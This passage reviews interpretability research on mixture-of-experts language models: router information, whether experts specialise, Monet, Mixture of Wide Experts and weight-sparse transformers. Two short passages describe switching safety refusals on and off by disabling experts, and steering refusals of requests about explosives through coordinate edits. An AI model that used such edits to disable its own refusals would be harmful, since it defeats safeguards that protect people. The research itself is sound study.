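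Even so, the choices can carry a lot of information. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b chooses four of 32 experts for each token in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 possible sets of four, so the choice in one layer carries up to about 15 bits, and the choices across all layers carry up to about 360 bits per token. Dynamic Latent Routing carries at most 1.25 bits per token. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites security research that treats expert choices as a privacy risk because they can reveal what a user wrote.

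### Load balancing

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, much like codebook collapse. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the share of assignments that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the expert's average softmax weight before the router discards the lower scores. With four experts, perfectly even use gives a penalty of 1, and sending every token to one expert with full weight gives 4. A newer method replaces the penalty with a small bias that it adds to each expert's score during selection. It raises the bias of any expert that receives too few tokens.

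The balancing method affects how distinct the experts are. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trained two models with a billion parameters that differed only in balancing method. In the three layers they measured, the average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. They attribute the difference to the gradients. When the router sends a token to an expert, training adjusts the expert's router vector and its input weights along the direction of that token's vector, so the two develop together. The penalty also adjusts the router vectors of all the other experts, which pulls them towards a common direction.

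Ahrac and colleagues then replaced the learned router with a running average of the vectors each expert had processed, and sent each token to the experts with the most similar averages. Prediction error rose only modestly, so a router does much the same job as k-means clustering. An expert's number mainly identifies a region of the model's vector space, which may not correspond to anything a person would name. Wang and colleagues prove that tokens with similar vectors must get similar router scores, but tokens with very different vectors can also share experts.

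### Whether experts have topics

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) compares two accounts of what experts do. In the first, each expert specialises in a single domain, such as medical text. In the second, called superposed specialisation, each expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics, just as a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated things. Under either account, each expert has to cover several narrow topics, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts.

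To measure how coherent each expert's topics were, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as stand-ins for narrow topics. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature helped the expert's score exceed the threshold for selection, and kept the 20 features that best distinguished the tokens it received. A language model described the features, and k-means sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The 20 features of a perfectly coherent expert would all fall into one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The actual average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller open model. One expert, for example, was active on both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

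These experts are clearly mixed, though less so than chance would make them. A score of 1 is a strict standard for a single domain, since a broad subject such as medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to only one expert, which may have separated related features. But a simpler test on gpt-oss-20b, which needs no SAE, also suggests that experts are mixed. They ran the model on about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code. A few experts strongly favoured one source, but most received each source's tokens at or below the rate at which those tokens occurred overall.

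Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect experts to mix unrelated topics. First, the theory of superposition suggests that topics that seldom occur together can share an expert's weights with little interference, so it is useful for a router to combine them. Second, training includes a load-balancing penalty for using experts unevenly. If a training batch consists mostly of computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code across all the experts, including those that already handle other topics.

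Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already tested the effect of load balancing in *Demons in the Detail*. Most open-source training software calculates the load-balancing penalty over a handful of sequences. In models trained this way, experts were used about equally often for every kind of text, and no expert's selection frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15. When the researchers calculated the penalty over the whole batch of several hundred sequences, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Calculating it over a small random sample of tokens from the whole batch gave nearly the same accuracy as using every token, so the improvement in accuracy came from the variety of text rather than the number of tokens.

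Some mixing is therefore a side effect of how developers implement the penalty, and reducing that mixing also improved the models. In a 15-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark rose from 48.1% to 54.3%. However, Qiu and colleagues measured only broad domains, and an expert that favours mathematics could still combine many unrelated narrow topics.

### Describing experts in words

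RouterInterp turns the SAE features into a written description of each expert. For each of 45 features, a language model receives passages in which the feature is active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. The model then summarises when the router selects the expert. A second language model tests the summary on new passages, as in Paulo and colleagues' labelling pipeline.

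On gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of the 100 tokens that most often went to each expert. Answering "active" every time would score 0.26. On OLMoE-1B-7B, the descriptions scored 0.60 and the token lists 0.34. Much of the improvement came from the SAE features, since descriptions based on whole passages without them scored only 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. Even with the features, the second model was wrong about more than half of the passages it labelled as active.

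Explaining this built-in code requires a post hoc tool. The router's score for each expert is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each coordinate contributed to a choice. But those coordinates hold features in superposition, so a person still has to recover the features to understand the sum. An explanation built on SAE features inherits the SAE's errors. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, the SAEs left 19–23% of the variance unexplained, the most of any layer tested, and their features were also least able to predict the router's choices there. A probe that used the strongest raw coordinates predicted those choices better.

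Wang and colleagues found that expert use is no easier to interpret over longer texts. They compared the experts that three MoE models used when processing 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions. Two solutions to the same question by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as two solutions by one model to different questions. Which model wrote a solution evidently influences the choice of experts about as much as which question it answers.

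In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost identical experts, so shared experts in these layers do not show that two prompts share a topic. The patterns diverged only once the model began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that late layers already represent the coming output, which starts in much the same way for every prompt in this model.

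### Clean neurons inside mixed experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It compares neurons inside experts with neurons in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The researchers tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of the typesetting language LaTeX, and trained probes for each concept on between one and 64 neurons. A probe on a single expert neuron often identified the concept almost perfectly, while probes on dense models usually needed several neurons.

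OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about a billion parameters per token, outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Neurons also tended to be cleaner in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%.

The method of comparison somewhat favours MoE models. For each concept, the result comes from the best expert in the best layer, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, whereas a dense model has only one feed-forward block per layer. Each probe also receives only tokens that the router sent to its expert, so a neuron that seems to respond to one concept on these tokens might respond to several unrelated things in text as a whole.

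Experiments on small artificial networks suggest that MoE models should have cleaner neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extended the toy models of Elhage and colleagues by dividing a network's 20 dimensions among four, ten or 20 experts. The networks had to represent 100 features. With more experts, the number of features per dimension fell towards one, which means less superposition. Features in separate experts cannot interfere with each other because each expert has its own weights. The MoE networks had higher reconstruction error than the dense one, but the gap narrowed with more experts.

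The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns individual neurons and the other concerns whole experts. In the expert that receives both preprocessor directives and the names of spices, one neuron could respond only to directives and another only to spices. Each neuron would then have a single meaning, but the expert's number would not distinguish the two topics. Mixing unrelated topics in one expert may even help its neurons keep single meanings, because it limits interference.

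Herbst and colleagues also claim that whole experts are interpretable, which is harder to reconcile with RouterInterp. They had a language model label hundreds of experts, and most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. For example, one expert in OLMoE's last layer closes LaTeX brackets. But half of their test passages were positive, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues applied this labelling method to their own test, which had 15% positive passages and stricter rules for a match, and it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

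The choice of examples probably explains part of the difference. Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert using the passages where it contributed most to the residual stream. An expert can have a clear role in those passages and still process many other tokens, to which it contributes little. The RouterInterp score also covers those other tokens.

A further test of the labels is weaker than it seems. Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts, in which each expert's label predicted that it would promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word's score. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, so this result shows little more than that the router chose the expert, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. In sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, close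 to the 87.5% expected by chance.

Disabling experts gives more direct evidence of their effects. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Fayyaz and colleagues, who could switch a model's safety refusals on and off by disabling a small set of experts. Such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but the same expert may take part in many others.

### Sequences of choices

A token passes through one set of experts in every layer, so its sequence of experts may be more informative than any single choice. Ye and colleagues first separate the part of a token's vector that can influence the router from the part that cannot. Suppose a router has two experts with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the token's vector is (0.9, 0.2, 0.7). The scores depend only on the token's first two numbers, so changing the 0.7 cannot affect the choice, although the chosen expert still receives it.

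In six MoE models, the part of a token's hidden state that the router uses changed greatly from one layer to the next. This part predicted the current layer's top expert with about 99% accuracy, but the next layer's with only about 35%. The rest of the hidden state predicted the next layer's top expert better, with 65–75% accuracy. Each layer therefore sorts tokens by different properties, and coarse choices from several layers can together identify something specific.

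They then recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with exactly the same path often had related meanings, even across languages. One path grouped "overseas" with two Chinese words for the same idea, and another grouped "cholesterol" and "sugar" with "grasa", the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed different paths depending on whether they marked a data type in Python, introduced a phrase or separated hours from minutes.

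Ye and colleagues tested which part of the vector produces these groups by sorting each part into 32 clusters per layer and grouping tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. An automatic scorer rated at least 95% of the groups interpretable, whichever part they came from. Groups based on the part that influences the router contained 4.3 different tokens per ten examples, compared with 1.1 for the other part and 1.4 for the whole vector. The part that influences the router therefore groups different words by what they do in context, while the other groups mostly contain one repeated word.

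Longer paths are bound to be more specific, just as longer code sequences in Dynamic Latent Routing are bound to be purer. Nine choices among 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens that agree on all nine are likely to have a lot in common. But longer paths also mean a much longer list of codes to label, and a path that only one token takes can't be interpreted by comparing the tokens that share it. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths even in ordinary MoE models, which makes these problems somewhat less severe.

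Ye and colleagues describe the two parts as control and content, and leave open whether editing one without the other would have separate effects on the output. An experiment by Ahrac and colleagues suggests that the roles overlap, because an expert also computes with the information used to select it. They kept OLMoE's choice of experts fixed and removed the direction of each chosen expert's router vector from that expert's input. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the model's error 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction did.

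### A routing record built into the model

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, change the architecture so that part of the reason for each choice is on record. Their routers receive a second vector, the routing state s, which has 128 numbers and is not available to the experts. After each MoE layer, the network adds a learned update to the state, and the next router computes its scores as

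z = Wₓx + Wₛs.

The state is the sum of all earlier updates, so its effect on a later choice splits exactly into one contribution per layer. Suppose the state in layer 10 gives expert 3 a score 1.2 points higher than expert 7. The contributions might be +0.9 from layer 2, −0.3 from layer 5 and +0.6 from layer 8, which add up to 1.2. Javat and Kazakov call the record of these contributions a routing ledger.

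They converted two small dense models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M, into MoE models with about 1.4 billion parameters and trained each version three times. The state added less than 1% to the computation per token. Perplexity was 0.19% higher for SmolLM2 and 0.06% lower for Gemma than in the same MoE models without a state. Results on other benchmarks varied too much to rule out a loss of more than one percentage point for Gemma.

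The trained routers depend heavily on the state. When Javat and Kazakov removed its contribution from one router's scores and kept everything else fixed, the router chose a different pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions for SmolLM2 and 69.9% for Gemma. More than 90% of the ledger's total contribution, ignoring signs, came from updates before the most recent one. But the models without a state performed about as well, so the state is not necessary for good routing.

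The ledger shows where a preference arose but not what it means, because the state's 128 numbers have no labels. It also omits everything that reaches the router through x. The updates with the largest entries don't always have the largest effects. When Javat and Kazakov deleted individual updates and reran the model, the rank correlation between an update's ledger entry and its effect was 0.37 for SmolLM2 and 0.82 for Gemma. A gradient-based score correlated more strongly with the effects, at 0.77 and 0.89.

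### Dictionaries indexed by expert

The router's choices may be useful in interpretability tools even if people cannot read them directly. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, kept Gemma 4 26B-A4B frozen and trained a separate dictionary of 512 features for each of the 128 experts in one layer. For each token, only the dictionaries of the eight experts the router chose are available, and each contributes up to four features.

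They compared this design with three controls. Two assign dictionaries by the rank of an expert's score (highest, second highest and so on). The third keeps one dictionary per expert but shuffles the assignment for every text. The table shows the share of variance in the experts' outputs that each design explains, either when it receives the outputs themselves or when it predicts them from the layer's input.

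| Dictionaries assigned by | Features considered per token | Reconstructing outputs | Predicting outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, same number of parameters | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank, same number of candidates | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled experts | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Indexing by expert performed best on both tasks with all three random seeds. Some of the advantage comes from the architecture and is not evidence about meaning. Each expert's outputs occupy at most 704 of the 2,816 available dimensions, so a dictionary assigned to one expert has a smaller space to cover. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much this contributes.

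Their method also took 10–12% longer to train for reconstruction than the control with the same number of parameters, even though it evaluates one-sixteenth as many features. The experiment covers one layer and only 10 million tokens, so the ranking could change with more training. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people can interpret the features or whether the features affect the model's output. They also did not compare the dictionaries with the experts' own neurons, which need no extra training and which Herbst and colleagues found to be relatively clean already.

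## Mixture of Wide Experts and Monet: expert layers designed to be read

An ordinary expert is hard to describe because it handles many unrelated topics. Its effects are also hard to trace because all the experts in a layer add their outputs to the same coordinates. Monet addresses the mixing of topics by giving each layer far more experts, while Mixture of Wide Experts makes effects easier to trace by giving each expert its own output coordinates.

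### Monet: 262,144 experts per layer

When a layer has fewer experts, each one has to cover more topics. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding from work on the model DeepSeekMoE. It fits the results of Chaudhari and colleagues, who found less superposition in toy networks with more experts. But storing many experts soon becomes impractical. Park and colleagues calculate that a million separate experts with one neuron each would need 4.3 billion parameters in every layer.

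Monet, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, assembles its experts from halves. Each layer stores two lists of 512 half-experts. Any half from one list can combine with any half from the other, which makes 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. In the simpler of two versions, the expert that combines halves i and j computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ,

where Uᵢ and bᵢ come from one list, Vⱼ and cⱼ come from the other, and σ is a nonlinear function. The experts are less separate than their number suggests, since each shares a half with 1,022 others. Monet also computes all the halves for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero, so its routing doesn't save computation as ordinary expert routing does.

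Monet is a little less accurate than ordinary models. After training on 100 billion tokens, the better version of Monet averaged 45.3%, 47.8% and 51.1% on eight benchmarks at sizes of 0.85, 1.4 and 4.1 billion parameters. Ordinary models with slightly fewer parameters averaged 46.3%, 48.4% and 52.0%.

To test whether the experts specialise, Park and colleagues deleted them by subject. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly there as in any other subject. Across the 14 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU, accuracy in the deleted subject fell by 0.4 to 5.5 points, with an average of 2.7, while accuracy in other subjects mostly changed by less than a point. These drops are larger than they look, because the model scored only about 35% and guessing gives 25%. In a version of Monet trained on computer code, deleting the Python experts lowered the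 Python score by 30.6 points and the scores for five other languages by an average of 1.1. Deleting the 4.1% of experts whose use correlated most with toxic text cut the probability of toxic output on toxic prompts from 0.93 to 0.77 and did not lower benchmark scores.

In an ordinary model of similar size, deleting the neurons for one subject damaged the other subjects more than deleting experts did in Monet. But about 6% of the neurons were deleted per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts, which may explain part of the difference.

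The deletions show that certain groups of experts hold much of the knowledge about a subject, but they don't show that each expert has one meaning. Park and colleagues label one expert "Bay Areas", but in seven of its ten published examples it activates on "Water" in the names of water agencies. They leave quantitative tests of such labels to future work. A reader also has to combine many experts to interpret each token. In sample output published with the code, 11 experts are active on "of" and 102 on "County".

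*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the neurons inside the experts. Wide networks with few active neurons tend to be easier to interpret, but training them directly takes a lot of compute. An expert layer is equivalent to such a network if you line up all the experts' neurons and set those of the unselected experts to zero. The paper's model, MoE-X, also limits activity within each expert and tends to select the experts with the fewest active neurons. Yang and colleagues report that, on chess and ordinary text, MoE-X is more interpretable than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and has lower perplexity than GPT-2.

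### A separate output for each expert

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, change where the experts write. A standard layer multiplies the full-length output of each selected expert e by its router weight αₑ and adds up the results. A Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) layer instead divides the coordinates of its output y among the experts. Every selected expert still receives the whole vector x, but it returns a shorter output uₑ(x) that fills only its own coordinates Sₑ:

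y on Sₑ = αₑ uₑ(x) if the router selects expert e, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a layer has four experts and four output coordinates, and the router selects experts 1 and 3 with weights 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Standard layer | MoWE layer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 returns | (1, 0.5, −1, 0) | 2 |
| Expert 3 returns | (0.5, −1, 2, 1) | −1 |
| Layer's output | (0.8, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | (1.2, 0, −0.4, 0) |

In the standard layer, the 0.2 in the third coordinate is the sum of −0.6 from expert 1 and 0.8 from expert 3, and many other pairs of contributions would give the same number. In the MoWE layer, the third coordinate can only come from expert 3.

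The full-sized models have 768 experts and 768 coordinates per layer, so each expert computes a single number. The router selects 38 experts for each token and leaves the other 730 coordinates of the layer's output at zero. Unlike the coordinates of an ordinary residual stream, those of a MoWE layer's output have a special status, because the router switches them on and off separately and rotating the output would mix them.

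The choice of experts is discrete, but the values they write are continuous. Choosing 38 of 768 experts can carry at most about 214 bits per layer, while the 38 values, at 16 bits each, take up another 608 bits. A list of the active experts therefore leaves out much of the layer's output. The separation also applies only to the output of one expert layer, which is added to a residual stream where the attention layers and the other expert layers write to the same 768 coordinates.

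As in Codebook Features, combinations of active units could carry meanings that the single units lack. *Interpretable by Construction*, a LessWrong post about small models with a similar aim, describes a plan to check whether pairs of experts that are often active together carry extra meanings.

### A task with 32 hidden causes

Mankash and colleagues first tested MoWE on artificial data with known causes. Each example has one of 32 hidden causes, which makes 18 of 256 input bits and eight of 128 target bits likely to be on. The model predicts the target bits from the input bits without being given the cause. The routed models choose four of 32 experts, and each MoWE expert has four coordinates of its own.

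MoWE, a standard expert model and a dense model all predicted 97.8% of the target bits correctly. The bits are partly random, and even a predictor given the cause would get only 97.8% right, so we can learn little about the models' relative ability from these scores. The task is useful for comparing how the models represent the causes.

In both routed models, the choice of experts carried about 4.3 of the 5 bits needed to identify the cause, but the models differed in their outputs. For each coordinate, Mankash and colleagues measured how much of its total correlation with the causes came from the cause it correlated with most strongly. This share was higher in MoWE than in the other two models. Setting one expert's coordinates to zero also harmed predictions for fewer causes in MoWE than zeroing a group of the same size did in the standard expert model. The group test somewhat favours MoWE,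 because groups of four are part of its design but arbitrary in the other model. The single-coordinate result does not have this problem.

Routing doesn't always follow the structure of the data. In a related task with 16 clusters of features, a MoWE without a load-balancing penalty reconstructed 97% of examples perfectly, although its routing carried almost no information about the cluster. A light penalty raised this information to 2.3 bits out of a possible 4. A penalty 500 times as strong reduced it to 0.4 bits and lowered accuracy to 95%.

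### Loss in language models

In the main experiment, Mankash and colleagues trained two dense and two MoWE language models, each with 19 layers, on 10 billion tokens, half from scientific documents and half from computer code. They matched the two types on computation per token, not on total parameters.

| | Dense | MoWE | Standard experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 104 million | 274 million | 364 million |
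| Operations per token | 133.2 million | 133.4 million | 137.8 million |
| Loss on new text | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.220 |

MoWE lowers loss by 0.035 relative to the dense model, while standard experts lower it by 0.232. The standard expert model has a third more parameters and uses 3.3% more computation, so separate outputs don't account for the whole gap. Even so, a developer who already wants an expert model would probably lose a good deal of accuracy by choosing MoWE.

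The small advantage over the dense model also depends on long training. In the run that Mankash and colleagues plot, MoWE had the higher loss until about 5.5 billion tokens. In an earlier 10-layer experiment with 5 billion tokens, MoWE finished with a loss of 2.96, compared with 2.89 for the dense model and 2.83 for a larger dense model with as many parameters as MoWE. The larger model used twice the computation per token but trained on half as many tokens, so its total training computation was about the same.

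With specially written software, the 19-layer MoWE took 2.4% longer than the dense model to process text, not counting the final vocabulary layer.

### Readability compared with sparse autoencoders

Mankash and colleagues then tested whether a language model could describe single coordinates. They scored 100 coordinates in each of the 19 layers, using one trained model of each type. For each coordinate, they took 1,024 new passages and ranked them by the coordinate's highest value in each passage. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote a description from the top 20 passages, then rated from 0 to 10 how well it fitted each of the next 20 passages. The fit r is the average rating divided by 10.

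A vague description such as "source code" could fit many coordinates. To correct for this, the judge also rated the same passages against a description of another coordinate from the same layer, which gives a second fit q. The readability score is

(r − q)/(1 − q).

The score is 0 if the right description does no better than the borrowed one, and 1 if the right description fits perfectly. For MoWE, r was 0.601 and q was 0.162, so the score is (0.601 − 0.162)/(1 − 0.162), or about 0.52.

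They also trained a TopK SAE on the same layer outputs of the dense and MoWE models. Each SAE had 12,288 features, with 38 active at a time, the same number as in MoWE. This makes the study an unusually direct comparison of readable units built in during training with units recovered afterwards.

| Units | Fit of own description | Fit of another description | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard experts, coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
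| Dense, coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| MoWE, coordinates after a random rotation | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| Dense, SAE features | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |
| MoWE, coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| MoWE, SAE features | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 |

MoWE's own coordinates scored about as well as SAE features from the dense model. The difference of 0.035 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.070, so it could be due to chance. Rotating the coordinates lowered the score a lot in MoWE but made no difference in the dense model, which supports the idea that MoWE's separate switches make individual coordinates meaningful.

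The right description fits its coordinate about equally well in every row. MoWE scores higher because its descriptions are less likely to fit other coordinates, as the other column shows. In the standard expert model, 56% of the top passages were computer code, so a broad description of code fitted many coordinates. In MoWE, 39% were code. The score therefore measures how distinctive the coordinates are as much as how clear each one is. It also covers only each coordinate's strongest uses.

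Herbst and colleagues found relatively clean neurons inside ordinary experts. The standard expert model's low score does not contradict this, because Mankash and colleagues scored the experts' combined outputs, not those neurons.

The SAEs could probably do better, since each one trained on only about 12 million examples and, on average, 52% of the features in the dense model's SAEs never became active. The scores leave out these features. Even so, the dense model's SAEs had about 5,800 working features per layer, against 768 coordinates in MoWE, so they can make finer distinctions. But MoWE's coordinates are exact, while the dense model's SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained.

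When the SAEs instead analysed the residual stream after each complete block, the MoWE model scored 0.523 and the dense model 0.506, a difference that could be due to chance. So the clearer units in one layer's output did not make the full stream noticeably easier to decompose.

Mankash and colleagues did not train SAEs on the standard expert model, which had by far the lowest loss. If its SAE features were as readable as the dense model's, a standard expert model with an SAE would be about as readable as MoWE and predict better.

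### Reusing coordinates on another prompt

Two case studies tested whether changing the coordinates affects the output. Given "A right angle is 90", MoWE predicts "degrees" with a probability of 71.5%, with 722 coordinates active, 38 in each layer. Mankash and colleagues selected a chain of four coordinates whose descriptions mention numbers or measurements and set them to zero. This lowered the pre-softmax score for "degrees" by 1.79, while zeroing random groups from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.15 in 95% of cases.

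However, the probability fell only to 67.0%. If the other words' scores had stayed the same, a drop of 1.79 would have lowered it to about 30%. Those scores must have fallen almost as much, so these coordinates support many possible next words rather than "degrees" in particular.

For the transfer test, the researchers took the seven largest positive values from the angle prompt, multiplied them by 1.5 and added them to the same coordinates for "A rectangle has four". The prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees". Adding the same values to 500 random sets of coordinates never produced this change. The probability of "sides" fell from 22.6% to 0.7%, but "degrees" reached only 9.8%, so most of the probability was spread across other tokens. The researchers chose this example and the strength of the edit after trying others, so the result is an illustration rather than an estimate of how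 often such transfers work.

### Detecting and refusing hazardous requests

The other case study tried to make the model refuse requests about building explosives. A sparse linear classifier learned to separate these requests from harmless ones, such as how to build a wooden birdhouse, using 15 of the model's coordinates. When the classifier detected a hazard, the researchers added seven stored values to the model's coordinates. These values came from a single example in which the model had begun to generate an apology.

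In tests, the combined system produced refusals for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and nine of 100 harmless ones. In the dense model, a similar classifier detected 86 of the hazardous requests, but adding seven values produced no new refusals.

The researchers defined a refusal narrowly. Every prompt ended with the assistant's unfinished reply "I am", and they counted a refusal if the next word was "unable", "sorry", "not" or "afraid". All 99 successful edits produced "not", and the researchers did not examine how the replies would have continued. The test requests used new sentence templates but the same 20 hazardous objects as the training requests, so the classifier may simply have recognised the objects.

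The comparison also favours MoWE. Seven values are about 1% of its active coordinates, but only 0.05% of the dense model's 14,592 coordinates, which are all active at once. Adding a full steering vector or a few SAE features to the dense model would be a fairer test.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Training can also make a network more readable without a discrete choice of codes or experts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small OpenAI models trained on Python code. After each training step, all but the largest weights in each matrix are set to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

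The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings needs nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

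Activations in these models remain continuous, and their size can matter. In the circuit that tracks nested lists, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and the size of this average represents the nesting depth. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

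Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar ability, a far larger penalty than MoWE's. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To try to get around this, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type.

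Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have a describable role. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied. A rule is good if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 25%. It must also work on new text and apply to at most half of all positions. This test is stricter than the readability score for MoWE because the description has to predict where a part affects the output, not just where it is active.

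In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably. In a pair of models that Drori trained on simple stories in 2026, 9.6% passed in the sparse version and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model, 0.4% passed. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore lack a reliable description, although about a quarter of those with large effects have one. Few individual weights in the dense models had a large effect, so the low rates may partly reflect how widely these models spread each computation.
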